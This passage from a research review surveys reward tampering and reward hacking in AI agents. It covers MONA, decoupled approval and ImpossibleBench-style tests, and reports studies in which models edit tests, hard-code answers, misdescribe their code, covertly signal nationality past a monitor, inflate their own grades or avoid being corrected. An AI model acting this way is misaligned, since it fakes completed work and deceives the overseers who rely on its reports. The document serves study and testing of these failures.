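| γ | Calendar repair (the workaround pays 1) | Honest work | Tampering | What the agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 0.87 | 10.0 | 0.8 | Workaround, honest work |
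| 0.95 | 1.08 | 12.0 | 1.5 | Repair, honest work |
| 0.97 | 1.63 | 20.0 | 7.3 | Repair, honest work |
| 0.99 | 2.45 | 60.0 | 60.5 | Repair, tampering |
| 0.999 | 2.94 | 600 | 951 | Repair, tampering |

This safe range doesn't always exist. A 200-step repair needs a γ above 0.9945, and an agent with a γ that high would also tamper. The range also shrinks as the agent gets better at tampering. If preparing to tamper takes only 10 steps, the agent tampers at any γ above 0.950. Tighter security that stretches the preparation to 500 steps raises the threshold to 0.999.

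Developers who train language models usually don't discount within an episode, so episode length matters instead. Over T steps, honest work earns 0.6T points and tampering earns T − 50, so tampering earns more in any episode longer than 125 steps. A developer who raised the limit from 100 steps to 200 to allow longer repairs would also make tampering score higher than honest work.

The risk of being caught can remove the agent's incentive to tamper. If developers would catch it during its preparation more than 40% of the time, and it would earn nothing after that, tampering lowers its expected return at any γ. But this risk also gives the agent a reason to hide what it is doing.

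An endless side reward gives the agent points from the first step, whereas tampering requires it to give up points first. Halfway through preparing to tamper, the agent is turning down 0.6 points a step for a larger, later reward, so it appears to be exercising self-control.

### An agent that can fool its own senses

In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau asked what an ideal planner would do if it could alter its own observations. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) restates their argument. The agent has access to a "delusion box", which replaces whatever the environment sends with whatever the agent prefers to see. Since this agent receives its reward as part of its observations, the box can show it the maximum reward of 1 at every step.

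Let P be the agent's estimate of the probability that such a box exists, and let r be the average reward for honest work. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most rP + (1 − P), generously assuming that a world without a box would give a reward of 1 at every step. If r is 0.6, using the box is better once P exceeds 1/1.4, or about 0.71. An agent that explores a world where the box exists can become almost certain that it does, so it ends up using the box.

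Ring and Orseau reached the same conclusion for agents that try to reach a goal and agents that try to predict their next observation. They made an exception for knowledge-seeking agents, which prefer observations they consider unlikely and learn nothing from ones they have faked. Hibbard points out that Ring and Orseau's arguments are written formally but are not complete proofs, and he considers knowledge-seeking agents too specialised to be a general answer.

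His own answer is to define what the agent wants over a model of the world instead of over its observations. The agent first finds the model q that best explains its history h of actions and observations. It then calculates

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u(h, z)

where z is a possible history of the model's hidden states, and the sum weights the utility of each by its probability. The hidden state might be whether the calendar program really handles every leap year. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 30% chance that it does. A passing test that is 95% likely if the code works and 5% likely if it doesn't raises that to 89%. If the agent has rigged the test, however, a pass is certain either way and the figure stays at 30%. Rigging the test gains it nothing, because its model includes its own actions. The agent has to repair the code.

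The weak point is that the designer must describe what the agent should look for in its model, such as working code or healthy people, before the agent has learned that model and without knowing how it will represent these things. The agent fails or keeps searching if the description matches nothing, and pursues a new proxy if it matches the wrong thing. Hibbard accepts that the approach won't work in arbitrary environments, and he supports it with two simple examples instead of a general proof. He does prove, under some common assumptions, that an agent able to modify its own utility function would choose not to.

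### Judging plans by the current reward

An agent might also rewrite the function that turns its observations into reward. Tom Everitt and colleagues addressed this in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Their agent predicts where each plan would lead and scores the result with its current reward function, even for steps after the plan has changed that function. In the example above, the agent does no useful work once it has tampered, so the current function gives those steps no points, although the altered one would give 1 point for each. At a γ of 0.999, the agent therefore scores working at 600 points and tampering at zero, and it keeps working.

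Such an agent may resist correction. If it foresees that a new reward function would change its later actions, it has a reason, under its current function, to stop developers from installing one. Everitt and colleagues therefore describe a variant that plans as if it would follow its current function whatever happened. This variant resembles the naive agent in Kleinberg and colleagues' analysis, but here the naivety is useful because it leaves the agent with no reason to change or protect the function.

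The method assumes that the agent can consult its reward function while planning and can predict what its plans will do. Ordinary language model training provides neither, since it only scores what the model did and reinforces whatever scored well. The method also assumes that the current reward function is worth keeping. If that function rewards passing tests, the agent will keep writing lookup tables.

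### Asking about a different action

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), Jonathan Uesato and colleagues proposed a way to keep agents from learning to tamper with the feedback that trains them. The agent takes one action but asks its supervisor about another, drawn independently from the same policy. Training then applies the feedback to the action it asked about. If the action it took corrupted the feedback, the benefit goes to whichever action it asked about, so tampering gets no special credit.

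Suppose the supervisor would rate honest work at 0.6 and tampering at 0, but tampering makes the system report a rating of 1 whatever the question. In ordinary training, tampering receives 1 and honest work 0.6, so the agent learns to tamper. With decoupled approval, an agent that tampers half the time receives an average of 0.8 when it asks about honest work and 0.5 when it asks about tampering, so it learns to work honestly. The gap between these averages, and so the training signal for honest work, shrinks as the agent tampers more. At 99% tampering, the gap is only 0.006.

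This works only if the corruption is the same for every question. If the agent could raise only the ratings for tampering, tampering would get the higher average rating once the agent tampered more than 60% of the time. The supervisor must also be able to judge an action's long-term worth when asked, because no later reward will correct the rating.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

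Myopic training reinforces each action using only the feedback on that action. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) combine it with approval from an overseer who looks ahead, a method they call Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). They think decoupled approval has a similar aim but depends on stronger assumptions.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to choose the action a, in state s, that maximises

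r(s, a) + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards expected at later steps. MONA replaces everything after the first term with a single number, so that the agent maximises

r(s, a) + A(s, a)

where A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer must give that estimate without seeing what actually happens next.

In the tampering example, an ordinary agent with γ at 0.995 values the first step of preparation at 156 points, because it counts everything that follows, and honest work at 120. A MONA agent gets no reward for that first step, only whatever approval the overseer chooses to give. If the overseer can't see how opening the scoring program would help the user, they give none, and the agent works honestly even if it knows exactly how to tamper. The overseer can withhold approval for this reason without recognising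 the plan as tampering.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that, when a MONA agent acts, it has an incentive to influence its current state, reward and approval, but not any later state or reward. An ordinary agent has an incentive to influence later states and rewards too. The MONA agent may therefore still try to mislead the overseer about its current action, but it has no reason to act now in ways that would help it mislead the overseer later.

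MONA can still produce long, useful plans, because approval works like reward shaping with a good estimate of value. If the approval A equals the value of the next state under the best policy, the agent acts optimally. If A equals that value under a human expert's policy, the agent earns at least as much as the expert would. The agent can therefore still complete a 20-step repair, as long as the overseer can see why each step helps.

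### Three tests

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. Within each setting, both methods used the same rewards and differed only in how far back training credited actions for those rewards.

The first setting was test-driven development. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A fixed copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The reward for the code was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. Because the model was already good at such problems, it was prompted to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement in training.

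After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to write tests that were correct but trivial. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and submitted code that returned its input unchanged. Leaving out the sorting also earned it 0.016 points for making the code eight characters shorter. The MONA agent sorted the list. In ten runs of each method, the MONA agents earned less measured reward on average, but their code did better on separate tests of whether it worked. Ordinary training had reinforced easy tests because they led to a high score for the code, while MONA reinforced tests only for their own quality.

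In the second setting, the model had to rewrite a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The team built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the applicant's income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4 points. The MONA agent came close to 0.4, and the ordinary agent exceeded it.

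The ordinary agent had learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh applicant, labelled for acceptance in the data, more favourably than an English one with identical finances. The monitor almost never detected this. When the team swapped only the nationalities, the ordinary agent's score dropped sharply and the MONA agent's barely changed. The ordinary agent still hid nationality in one experiment where the team accidentally rewarded mentioning it, so the monitor's penalty can't be the only reason for the hiding. The team thinks the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training.

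The third setting, Camera Dropbox, was a 4×4 grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 for each step. The designers wanted only one box in the hole, and the episode ended when a camera detected a box going in. But an agent could use one box to block the camera's view and then push in both. Tampering here is a small-scale investment, because blocking the camera takes steps and brings reward only later.

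Here the researchers varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised. With perfect approval, an agent that looked one step ahead pushed in one box, as intended, while those that looked further ahead learned to block the camera. With noisier approval, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task at all. This left a middle range where it succeeded without cheating, like the one between 0.947 and 0.990 above. When the researchers changed the grid so that blocking the camera took more boxes, longer horizons became safe.

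The clearest numbers come from a neural-network version, for which *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results from the original team's released data. After ordinary training, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. Under MONA, it never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. MONA also worked on an agent that started out always cheating, so its benefit comes from changing what training reinforces as well as from keeping the agent from discovering the trick.

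### Where the foresight comes from

This depends on how the overseer determines approval. In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgement with a simulated outcome, in which a frozen copy of the model read the agent's summary and made the decision. The agent learned to signal nationality to the copy, and the cheating returned even though training was still myopic.

This seems to conflict with the hindsight experiments of Liang and colleagues, where simulated outcomes made a shopping chatbot more honest. The experiments differ in what the agent could influence. The chatbot's exaggerations couldn't change the features of a simulated television, but the frozen loan officer read only the agent's summary. Farquhar and colleagues think hindsight may help with a single flattering answer, but they recommend foresight for future systems that can plan over many steps.

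The MONA paper ranks ways of producing approval from safest to least safe. In the safest, the overseer approves an action only if it would help the overseer finish the task personally. That rules out many good plans, so the paper predicts that it will often be better for the overseer to judge whether the action would help the agent. An overseer could also consult a prediction market, but traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high score and lead the overseer to approve the hack. In the least safe, the overseer plays out the whole task and bases approval on the real result, which turns MONA back into ordinary reinforcement learning.

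Heath began to test approval that comes from a trained model. He trained one classifier to predict intended behaviour and another to predict cheating, and used the difference between their predictions as approval. In his best run the agent never cheated, but it did what he wanted only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. An agent that mostly fails at a task has had little opportunity to cheat at it, so this result is almost no evidence yet on whether learned approval is safe.

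### What MONA gives up

A MONA agent will almost always earn less reward than an ordinary one, because it isn't trying to maximise the total. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, which top players took for a blunder but which turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have disapproved of it. In Go, that disapproval would only have made the agent play worse, since the reward for winning is exactly right. When the reward might be wrong, the overseer can't tell whether a move that nobody understands is brilliant or a hack.

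MONA's creators advised against using it for the systems of early 2025, and recommended that developers watch for reward hacking and fix the reward when they found it. They made an exception where a developer can't tolerate even rare hidden failures, because training an agent against an imperfect monitor can teach it to evade the monitor.

MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. In the test-driven setting, the agent could have written code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer, just as a coding agent could add the line for 29 February 2024. Developers have to choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge. The agent can still learn a longer hack if the preparation earns reward or approval on its own.

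### Does short-sighted training make a short-sighted agent?

MONA's theorem is about what training rewards, so a trained agent could still act on aims that its training never rewarded. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this, and cite Richard Ngo's 2020 argument that a model might learn to optimise for itself, whatever the horizon of its training.

Critics who expect future systems to plan much as people do make this case more strongly. People make plans that last longer than any experience they have learned from. A ten-year-old, for example, can have a 30-year career in mind. Similarly, an agent that works out the consequences of its plans and finds some of them attractive need not limit its planning to the length of its training episodes. The agent also can't distinguish a penalty for breaking rules from a penalty for being caught, so training may teach it to break rules whenever it can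 get away with it. But the critics' main objection to MONA is that it would make agents less capable, because an overseer can't approve the steps of an idea that no human would have had.

MONA's defenders reply that all reinforcement learning reinforces only behaviour that brings reward within a limited time. Secretly seizing power should become attractive only if it brings reward within that time, which has so far been short. They accept that an agent might still acquire long-term aims by accident, which is why they want MONA even though they expect ordinary training to reward only fairly short-term results. But they say this possibility shows only that things could go wrong. The critics agree, and treat accidental aims as a secondary worry.

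The two sides also disagree about how good an overseer has to be. Defenders say it only needs to be good enough that the agent can't systematically exploit it, and that developers could reach this standard by having each trusted model help oversee the next. Critics answer that good oversight may stop an agent from misbehaving without stopping it from wanting to, so it might still misbehave if it became certain that nobody would notice. The dispute over time horizons depends on whether agents learn their aims mainly from what training has rewarded or can extend those aims by reasoning. MONA's experiments can't settle this dispute because they used two-step tasks or a small grid.

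### Do trained agents want reward?

The delusion box example assumes an agent that plans only for reward. Alex Turner argued in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that reinforcement learning need not produce such an agent. Training uses reward to strengthen whatever led to it. An agent rewarded for repairing bugs may come to value repaired bugs, or passed tests, without thinking about reward. If it values repaired bugs, it might even avoid tampering with its reward, because that would leave more bugs unrepaired.

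On this view, whether the agent discovers tampering matters more than γ. Training can reinforce tampering only after the agent has tampered and received the reward. An agent that chose the right move half the time at each of the 50 preparation steps would complete them about once in 10¹⁵ runs, and it would get no reward for partial progress. Even after training on a series of lesser exploits, the model that Denison and colleagues tested seldom rewrote its reward code. But an agent that can plan can predict the reward without first finding it by chance, and a language model's training data may include descriptions of how developers train and score models.

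Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) argues that reward-seeking is plausible but is only one of several related aims an agent might develop. Training favours any aim that reliably produces the behaviour that training selects, and a single simple aim that applies in every task may have an advantage. One agent might seek reward for the whole episode, another might seek a high score for its current action only, and a third might try to keep developers using it, even if that means less reward. Redwood Research sees signs of reward-seeking in some current models, but says it is far from certain that such agents will arise, partly because inoculation prompting may let well-behaved models do well in training too.

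It also distinguishes these aims from habits. A coding agent that hard-codes answers whenever a test is wrong may have learned only that trick, so hard-coded answers are poor evidence that the agent wants reward. A better test would be to offer the agent full control over its own training in a sealed environment and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum, but the agent may not believe the offer. If developers train the agent against this test, it may learn to distrust such offers, or it may become one that gives up reward to stay in use and is harder to detect.

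For an agent that does want reward, the danger depends on how long it thinks the episode lasts. An agent that expects its reward after a short task has little time to seize control, while one that treats its whole working life as a single episode has much more, as in the tampering example but on a larger scale. Redwood suggests that MONA could produce agents that care only about the current action, since it scores each action separately. Developers could then set the approval close to zero when they deploy the agent, so that every action's return depends on the final result and the agent cooperates with itself across actions to do the job. Such an agent would find it almost impossible to take over in a single action. Redwood finds this only somewhat reassuring, because the agent might still find ways to cooperate with itself on something worse.

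### Models that grade themselves

When tampering needs no preparation, the agent's horizon is irrelevant. Africa and Ting (2026) prove this in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* for an agent that can always take an action worth the maximum reward of 1. If honest work earns at most 0.6, tampering is better by at least 0.4 points at every discount factor γ, including zero. MONA's short horizon would therefore not protect against this kind of tampering.

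Researchers tested the idea by letting models grade their own work. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B each trained for 500 rounds on classifying film reviews, doing single-digit arithmetic and summarising news articles. In one condition, the model's grade for its own answer was its reward. In another, the model still graded itself, but its reward came from an outside measure of accuracy. In a third, the model received the outside reward and did not grade itself. Comparing the first two conditions separates the effect of controlling the reward from ordinary overconfidence.

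When Llama's reward for writing summaries was the grade it gave itself, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. Accuracy was about 0.20 when the reward came from outside and Llama did not grade itself. The gap between grade and accuracy for summaries reached 0.92 when the grade was the reward. It was still 0.55 when the grade did not affect the reward, so more than half of the gap was present without any incentive to inflate grades. For film reviews, where the right answer is clear, the gap was about 0.20 with the incentive and close to zero or negative without it. Mistral kept its arithmetic accuracy at 0.75 while inflating its grades, so a model can learn to do a task and to inflate its grades at the same time.

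The results don't show that either model had reward as a goal. Giving a high grade is easy, and training reinforced it each time, so Turner's account would also predict this behaviour. The experimenters also gave the models control of the reward, whereas in practice an agent would have to find its own way to tamper with it. Africa and Ting recommend keeping a model's self-assessment separate from its reward. They warn that this may not be enough for a more capable model, which could inflate its grades because it expects them to affect whether developers deploy it.

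## Testing whether an agent resists shortcuts

Developers can test whether an agent resists shortcuts by asking whether it prefers money now or later, asking what it would do in a dilemma, or giving it a task with a shortcut and observing what it does. Questions take little effort, but the agent's answers change with the wording and can differ sharply from its behaviour. Tasks show that behaviour directly, provided the developer can tell cheating from honest success.

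### Money now or money later

The usual test of time preference is a forced choice between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later. Rios-Sialer and colleagues, who steered a small model's time preference, favour such questions because they separate preference from effort, attention and planning. Because the questions don't test those abilities, the answers can't show whether a model would carry out a long plan.

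Researchers draw a discount curve from sums that a model values equally. Suppose a model values $2,000 in a year the same as $1,000 now. The equivalent sum in five years would be $6,000 if it discounts hyperbolically, but $32,000 if it discounts exponentially, because exponential discounting would halve the value every year. Researchers offered GPT-4o a choice between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of one month to five years. A hyperbolic curve fitted its choices closely, while an exponential one fitted them poorly. The hyperbolic fit also improved with model size, although the main analysis left out models whose choices were too inconsistent to give a curve. The $1,000 was always available immediately, so these choices don't show whether GPT-4o's preference would reverse as both sums came nearer.

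Other models have no steady preference to measure. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models eight choices between small sums, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks, and asked where they would first switch to the later payment. They then told the models to be future-oriented or present-oriented. The calculated discount factors could differ by at most 0.33 between the two instructions, and only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini came close to that maximum. Some models, including GPT-4o, discounted later payments more steeply when told to be future-oriented. Llama 3.1 8B's answers were scattered, while Grok-3 gave the same answer in every trial, which a developer using a single prompt might mistake for a firm preference.

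Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, varied the delay and the extra money offered for waiting. Qwen3-4B required less extra money for longer waits, the opposite of discounting, while the larger Qwen3-8B showed the normal pattern. In a separate test with gambles, models whose prompts described mild fear never gambled. In calm written reasoning, they treated the fear as an instruction about how to choose.

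Models may treat questions about time in the same way. Ozer and Nti (2026) examined this in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* using the Kirby questionnaire, 27 choices that psychologists use to estimate k, the steepness of hyperbolic discounting. k is about 0.00016 per day for someone who values $54 today and $55 in 117 days equally, and about 0.25 for someone who values $11 today and $30 in a week equally. The questionnaire can't measure k outside this range.

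The study tested seven models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.6 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3, Qwen3.7-Plus, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each model answered the questionnaire 30 times in each condition. Without pressure, the models' median discount rate, k, ranged from 0.0003 to 0.006, which makes $100 in 100 days worth between about $97 and $63 now. In fresh conversations, a sentence telling the model to think it was under pressure raised k 2.8-fold overall, though k didn't change for GPT-5.6, Kimi or Claude Sonnet. When the same sentence followed a first round of answers, k rose 12.6-fold.

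Ozer and Nti conclude that models respond to a repeated question as if it were a request for a different answer. The prompt's wording probably encouraged this. In the pilot study where the wording originated, the sentence also included a request for "honest responses for the same questions", which suggests that something was wrong with the first responses. A different prompt, which described repeated failure and criticism without mentioning pressure, raised k only 1.4-fold. The rise disappeared once Ozer and Nti excluded runs in which a model gave the same letter for every question.

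### What a model says it would do

Dilemmas test resistance to shortcuts more directly, because they offer the model an actual shortcut. In one of Ozer and Nti's dilemmas, the model could mark a failing test as skipped so that the test suite appeared to pass. In another, it could quietly use computing capacity reserved for another team. Each prompt applied one of five levels of pressure, from none to a threat of shutdown. Half of the prompts also told the model to adopt human-like impulses, including stress and a drive for self-preservation.

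When the models answered as themselves, they chose the shortcut in 1 of 700 dilemmas. When they role-played having human-like impulses, they chose it in 64 of 700, and each step up in pressure raised the odds of a shortcut by 40%. DeepSeek and Qwen made nearly all of these choices. In role-play, DeepSeek took the shortcut in 25% of dilemmas without pressure and in 65% under the threat of shutdown.

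Developers can learn little from either version of the test. Four models (both Claudes, GPT-5.6 and Kimi) refused every shortcut in 200 dilemmas each, so the test can't distinguish between them. The role-play prompts did produce differences, but the models were asked to show human weakness, so those that did were following instructions.

### Tasks that no honest solution can pass

A coding task shows more clearly whether an agent takes shortcuts if honest work can't pass its tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) makes such tasks from two existing collections: 103 single-file programming problems and 349 repairs to real multi-file software. One version of each task changes the expected answer in a single test so that it contradicts the written specification. The other adds tests that contradict the existing ones. The prompt told the agent to follow the specification,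 leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so an agent that passed had broken these rules.

When one expected answer in the tests was changed, GPT-5 cheated on 2.9% of the one-file problems and 76% of the larger repairs. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote code that checked for a test's input, or that counted calls to a function and returned a different answer the second time. GPT-5 once created a value that counted as equal to any text, so two contradictory tests both passed. Models that were better at the original tasks generally cheated more, but newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

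Zhong and colleagues then changed the conditions, mostly using the tasks with contradictory tests:

| Change | Effect on cheating |
|---|---|
| Stricter prompt, one-file problems | GPT-5 fell from 92% to 1%; o3 fell from over 85% to 33% |
| Stricter prompt, larger repairs | GPT-5 fell from 66% to 54%; Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 55% to 50% |
| A way to stop and call for a person, larger repairs | GPT-5 fell from 54% to 9%; o3 fell from 49% to 12%; Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less |
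| One submission instead of several with feedback, larger repairs | The average fell from 38% to 33%, but honest passes on ordinary tasks fell from 83% to 80% |
| Hidden tests | Fell almost to zero, but agents did worse on ordinary tasks |
| Read-only tests | Agents could no longer gain by editing tests, but could still write code for particular tests |

Giving agents a way to stop mattered even though the prompt already told them to stop when they found a bad test. Without it, an agent that reported the problem still received a failure message and had to continue. Some of the cheating may therefore have occurred because agents had no honest way to finish.

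The models in this study date from 2025, so their cheating rates are weak evidence about current models. The design is still useful because a program can detect cheating by running the tests. When Zhong and colleagues instead asked language models to spot cheating from transcripts, these monitors caught 86% to 89% of cheats on the one-file problems but only 42% to 65% on the larger repairs. One monitor accepted an agent's claim that it had broken the specification for "backward compatibility".

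### Comparing words with deeds

Ozer and Nti used the same idea to check whether their models did what they had said they would do. They wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with four correct tests and one that contradicted the specification. One task was to write a function that identifies leap years, and the bad test treated 1900 as a leap year. The agent could read and write files, run the tests and submit a report. The researchers told the agent to implement the specification and leave the test file alone, and that the task would be accepted when all tests passed.

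Five models each attempted every task under three levels of pressure, with and without a note that a human auditor would review all file changes. That made 120 runs per model. A run counted as cheating if the agent edited the test file, or if its code passed the bad test after the experimenters restored the original tests.

Ozer and Nti registered four predictions and their planned analysis for this part of the study before collecting the coding data. Two of the predictions failed. Pressure raised the odds of cheating by 76% and the auditor note lowered them by 40%, but after a correction for testing four predictions, both p-values were 0.093, above the usual limit of 0.05. The results suggest both effects but don't establish either.

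The other two predictions held. The first was about excuses in the earlier dilemmas. Answers that chose a shortcut contained an average of 3.2 excuses, such as necessity or a promise to fix the problem later, compared with 0.02 in honest answers. The second was that a model's words would be a poor guide to its actions. GPT-5.6 had refused every shortcut in the dilemmas, mostly on moral grounds when role-playing, but then cheated in 103 of 120 coding runs.

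That contrast is stronger evidence than the overall correlation of 0.30 between stated and actual cheating. The correlation comes from only 15 data points across five models, so the true value could be anywhere from slightly negative to about 0.7.

### What the exploratory runs add

Ozer and Nti designed their remaining analyses after the registration, many after seeing results, so these findings need confirmation. They added Gemini and Kimi and had two language models judge the report from each cheating run. The last column below shows how many reports both judges rated as explaining the conflict clearly.

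| Model | Status of the runs | Runs with cheating | Cheating runs with a clear explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Registered | 0 of 120 | None to explain |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Registered | 0 of 120 | None to explain |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Registered | 78 of 120 (65%) | 23 of 78 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | Registered | 83 of 120 (69%) | 30 of 83 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Registered | 103 of 120 (86%) | 19 of 103 |
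| Kimi K3 | Exploratory | 83 of 120 (69%) | 70 of 83 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Exploratory | 120 of 120 (100%) | 0 of 120 |

In 97% of all cheating runs, the agent recognised in its reasoning that the test contradicted the specification. Kimi and Qwen cheated equally often, but Kimi usually disclosed it and asked for the test to be corrected. Gemini never explained the conflict. In some reports, the agent disguised the result in technical language. GPT-5.6, for example, described code that converted 100°C to 210°F as preserving a "calibration expectation".

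The kind of pressure also seemed to matter. Among the three registered models that cheated, the cheating rate rose from 68% to 86% when the prompt described repeated failure and criticism, but was 67% under a threat of shutdown. The auditor note reduced GPT-5.6's cheating from 97% to 75% and Kimi's from 95% to 43%. DeepSeek's and Qwen's rates hardly changed, although detection came up more often in their reasoning when the note was present.

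The largest effect came from telling the agents in their instructions that the specification took priority over a contradictory test, that they should leave such a test failing and explain why, and that reporting the conflict was an acceptable outcome. With this addition, none of the seven models cheated in 40 runs each, or 280 runs in total. In the matching runs without it, the five models that cheated did so 88% of the time.

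This makes the original cheating look partly like a response to unclear instructions. The agents had to follow the specification and pass every test, and nobody had told them which took priority. But confusion doesn't explain the misleading reports, since an agent that thought the tests took priority could have said so. The experiment can't show whether stating the priority or permitting an unfinished task made the difference, because the addition did both.

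The same instruction may also fail on larger jobs. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, strict wording nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on one-file problems, but its cheating rate on the larger repairs was still 54%. Ozer and Nti's tasks were closer to the one-file problems, and most needed only a few lines of code.

### Small worlds with a hidden score

Coding tests can detect when an agent breaks the rules, but they don't show how training on a flawed reward changes it. Jan Leike and colleagues introduced the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small puzzle worlds, in 2017 to test this. In some of them, the agent receives a visible reward, while a hidden score measures how well it does what the designer wanted. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted these worlds to text and told the models which actions were available, but not the goal or the rules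 for earning reward.

Four untrained models (that is, models with no practice in these worlds) each played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps. These are some of the average scores:

| World | Possible shortcut | Model | Visible reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | A short path that brings a penalty only when a supervisor is present | GPT-5-mini | 28.1 | 13.4 |
| Tomato Watering | A bucket that makes every tomato look watered | GPT-5-mini | 13.3 | 3.4 |
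| Boat Race | Stepping on and off one rewarded arrow instead of doing laps | GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Boat Race | The same | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 |
| Safe Interruptibility | Avoiding or disabling an off switch | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | −1.6 | 41.3 |

An agent can get a good hidden score by accident. Qwen3-235B-Thinking appeared to accept being switched off, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an object to collect. It walked onto the tile, and after the shutdown it concluded that it had picked the object up.

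A bad score isn't always reward hacking. In Boat Race, GPT-5-mini fell into a loop between two squares, but its visible reward was also lower than that of the model that did laps. In Absent Supervisor, the models took the short path whether or not the supervisor was there, so they weren't exploiting the supervisor's absence.

Çağatan and Zhao then trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward in four of the worlds. Before training, the models scored badly on both the visible reward and the hidden score. After training on Boat Race, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models earned about 22 points of visible reward by looping, with a hidden score near zero. In Absent Supervisor, the largest model reached about 40 on visible reward and 25 on the hidden score, while the 7-billion-parameter model reached 25 and 10, a proportionally larger gap. Budget limits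 ended the largest model's runs on these two worlds before training had settled.

They tried several repairs, mostly on Absent Supervisor:

- Finer credit assignment, which compared different actions taken from the same state, led to the same shortcut.
- A prompt that encouraged exploration only delayed it.
- Showing the model its last ten steps instead of two made no difference.
- A small bonus for varied output had no effect on the shortcuts, and a bonus ten times larger made the model incoherent.

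Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failures to poor exploration, because the models found an easy reward at once and never tried the safe route. They may be right, but more exploration might not have helped. In Boat Race, Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned about 24 points by doing laps and the trained models earned about 22 by looping, so an agent that discovered laps would have had little reason to prefer them. When no supervisor is present, the short path earns more than the safe one. The repairs targeted how the agents learned and left the flawed visible reward unchanged.

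One world in the set, Whisky Gold, does test impatience. An agent can drink whisky for a small reward on its way to the goal, but its actions then become mostly random. All four untrained models scored close to the estimated maximum. A developer couldn't tell from these scores alone which models skipped the whisky, and would have to count how often each one drank it.

### A procedure for builders

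A developer with a coding agent can combine these designs into one test:

1. **Make each task in two versions.** The ordinary version shows whether the agent can do the work. The impossible one has a test that contradicts the specification, such as a calendar test that expects 1900 to be a leap year. Check that neither the correct solution nor unchanged code passes it. Zhong and colleagues had to discard 8.8% of their single-answer changes to the larger repairs because one of the two did pass.
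2. **Include an honest way out.** Give the agent an action that reports the conflict and ends the run, then repeat some runs without it to see how much cheating came from having no exit. Count how often the agent uses the exit on ordinary tasks too, since an agent that reports every task as impossible never cheats but is useless.
3. **Vary the pressure and the wording.** Change one thing at a time, such as a history of failure, a deadline, an auditor or the strictness of the prompt, and start a fresh conversation for every run. Switch off any memory of earlier sessions. In Ozer and Nti's pilot, a model with memory asked whether a question was connected to their reward hacking paper.
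4. **Score actions from the files.** Compare the test file with the original, restore it, and run the agent's code again. Code that passes the impossible test is a cheat, whatever the report says.
5. **Score the report separately.** Record whether it explains the conflict clearly, mentions it partly, leaves it out or misdescribes the code. A search for keywords won't do, because Ozer and Nti's found 95 disclosures where their judges found 259 that were at least partial. A person should check a sample of the judges' decisions. Ozer and Nti did this for the dilemmas but not for the coding reports, and one of the judges was GPT-5.6, which was also one of the models under test.
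6. **Test patience with tasks the agent can finish.** On an impossible task, honest work never earns the reward, so waiting can't pay. Offer a choice like the one between the calendar workaround and the repair, and vary the length of the repair to see whether the delay changes what the agent does.

The developer should also choose the main comparisons before the first run. Ozer and Nti planned to treat all pressure as one effect, and noticed only afterwards that criticism and threats of shutdown seemed to work differently. In a new experiment, the developer could register that difference as the main prediction.

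### How many clean runs are enough

Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each cheated in none of 120 runs, but their true rates could be above zero. If an agent cheats with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no cheats in 120 runs is

(1 − p)¹²⁰

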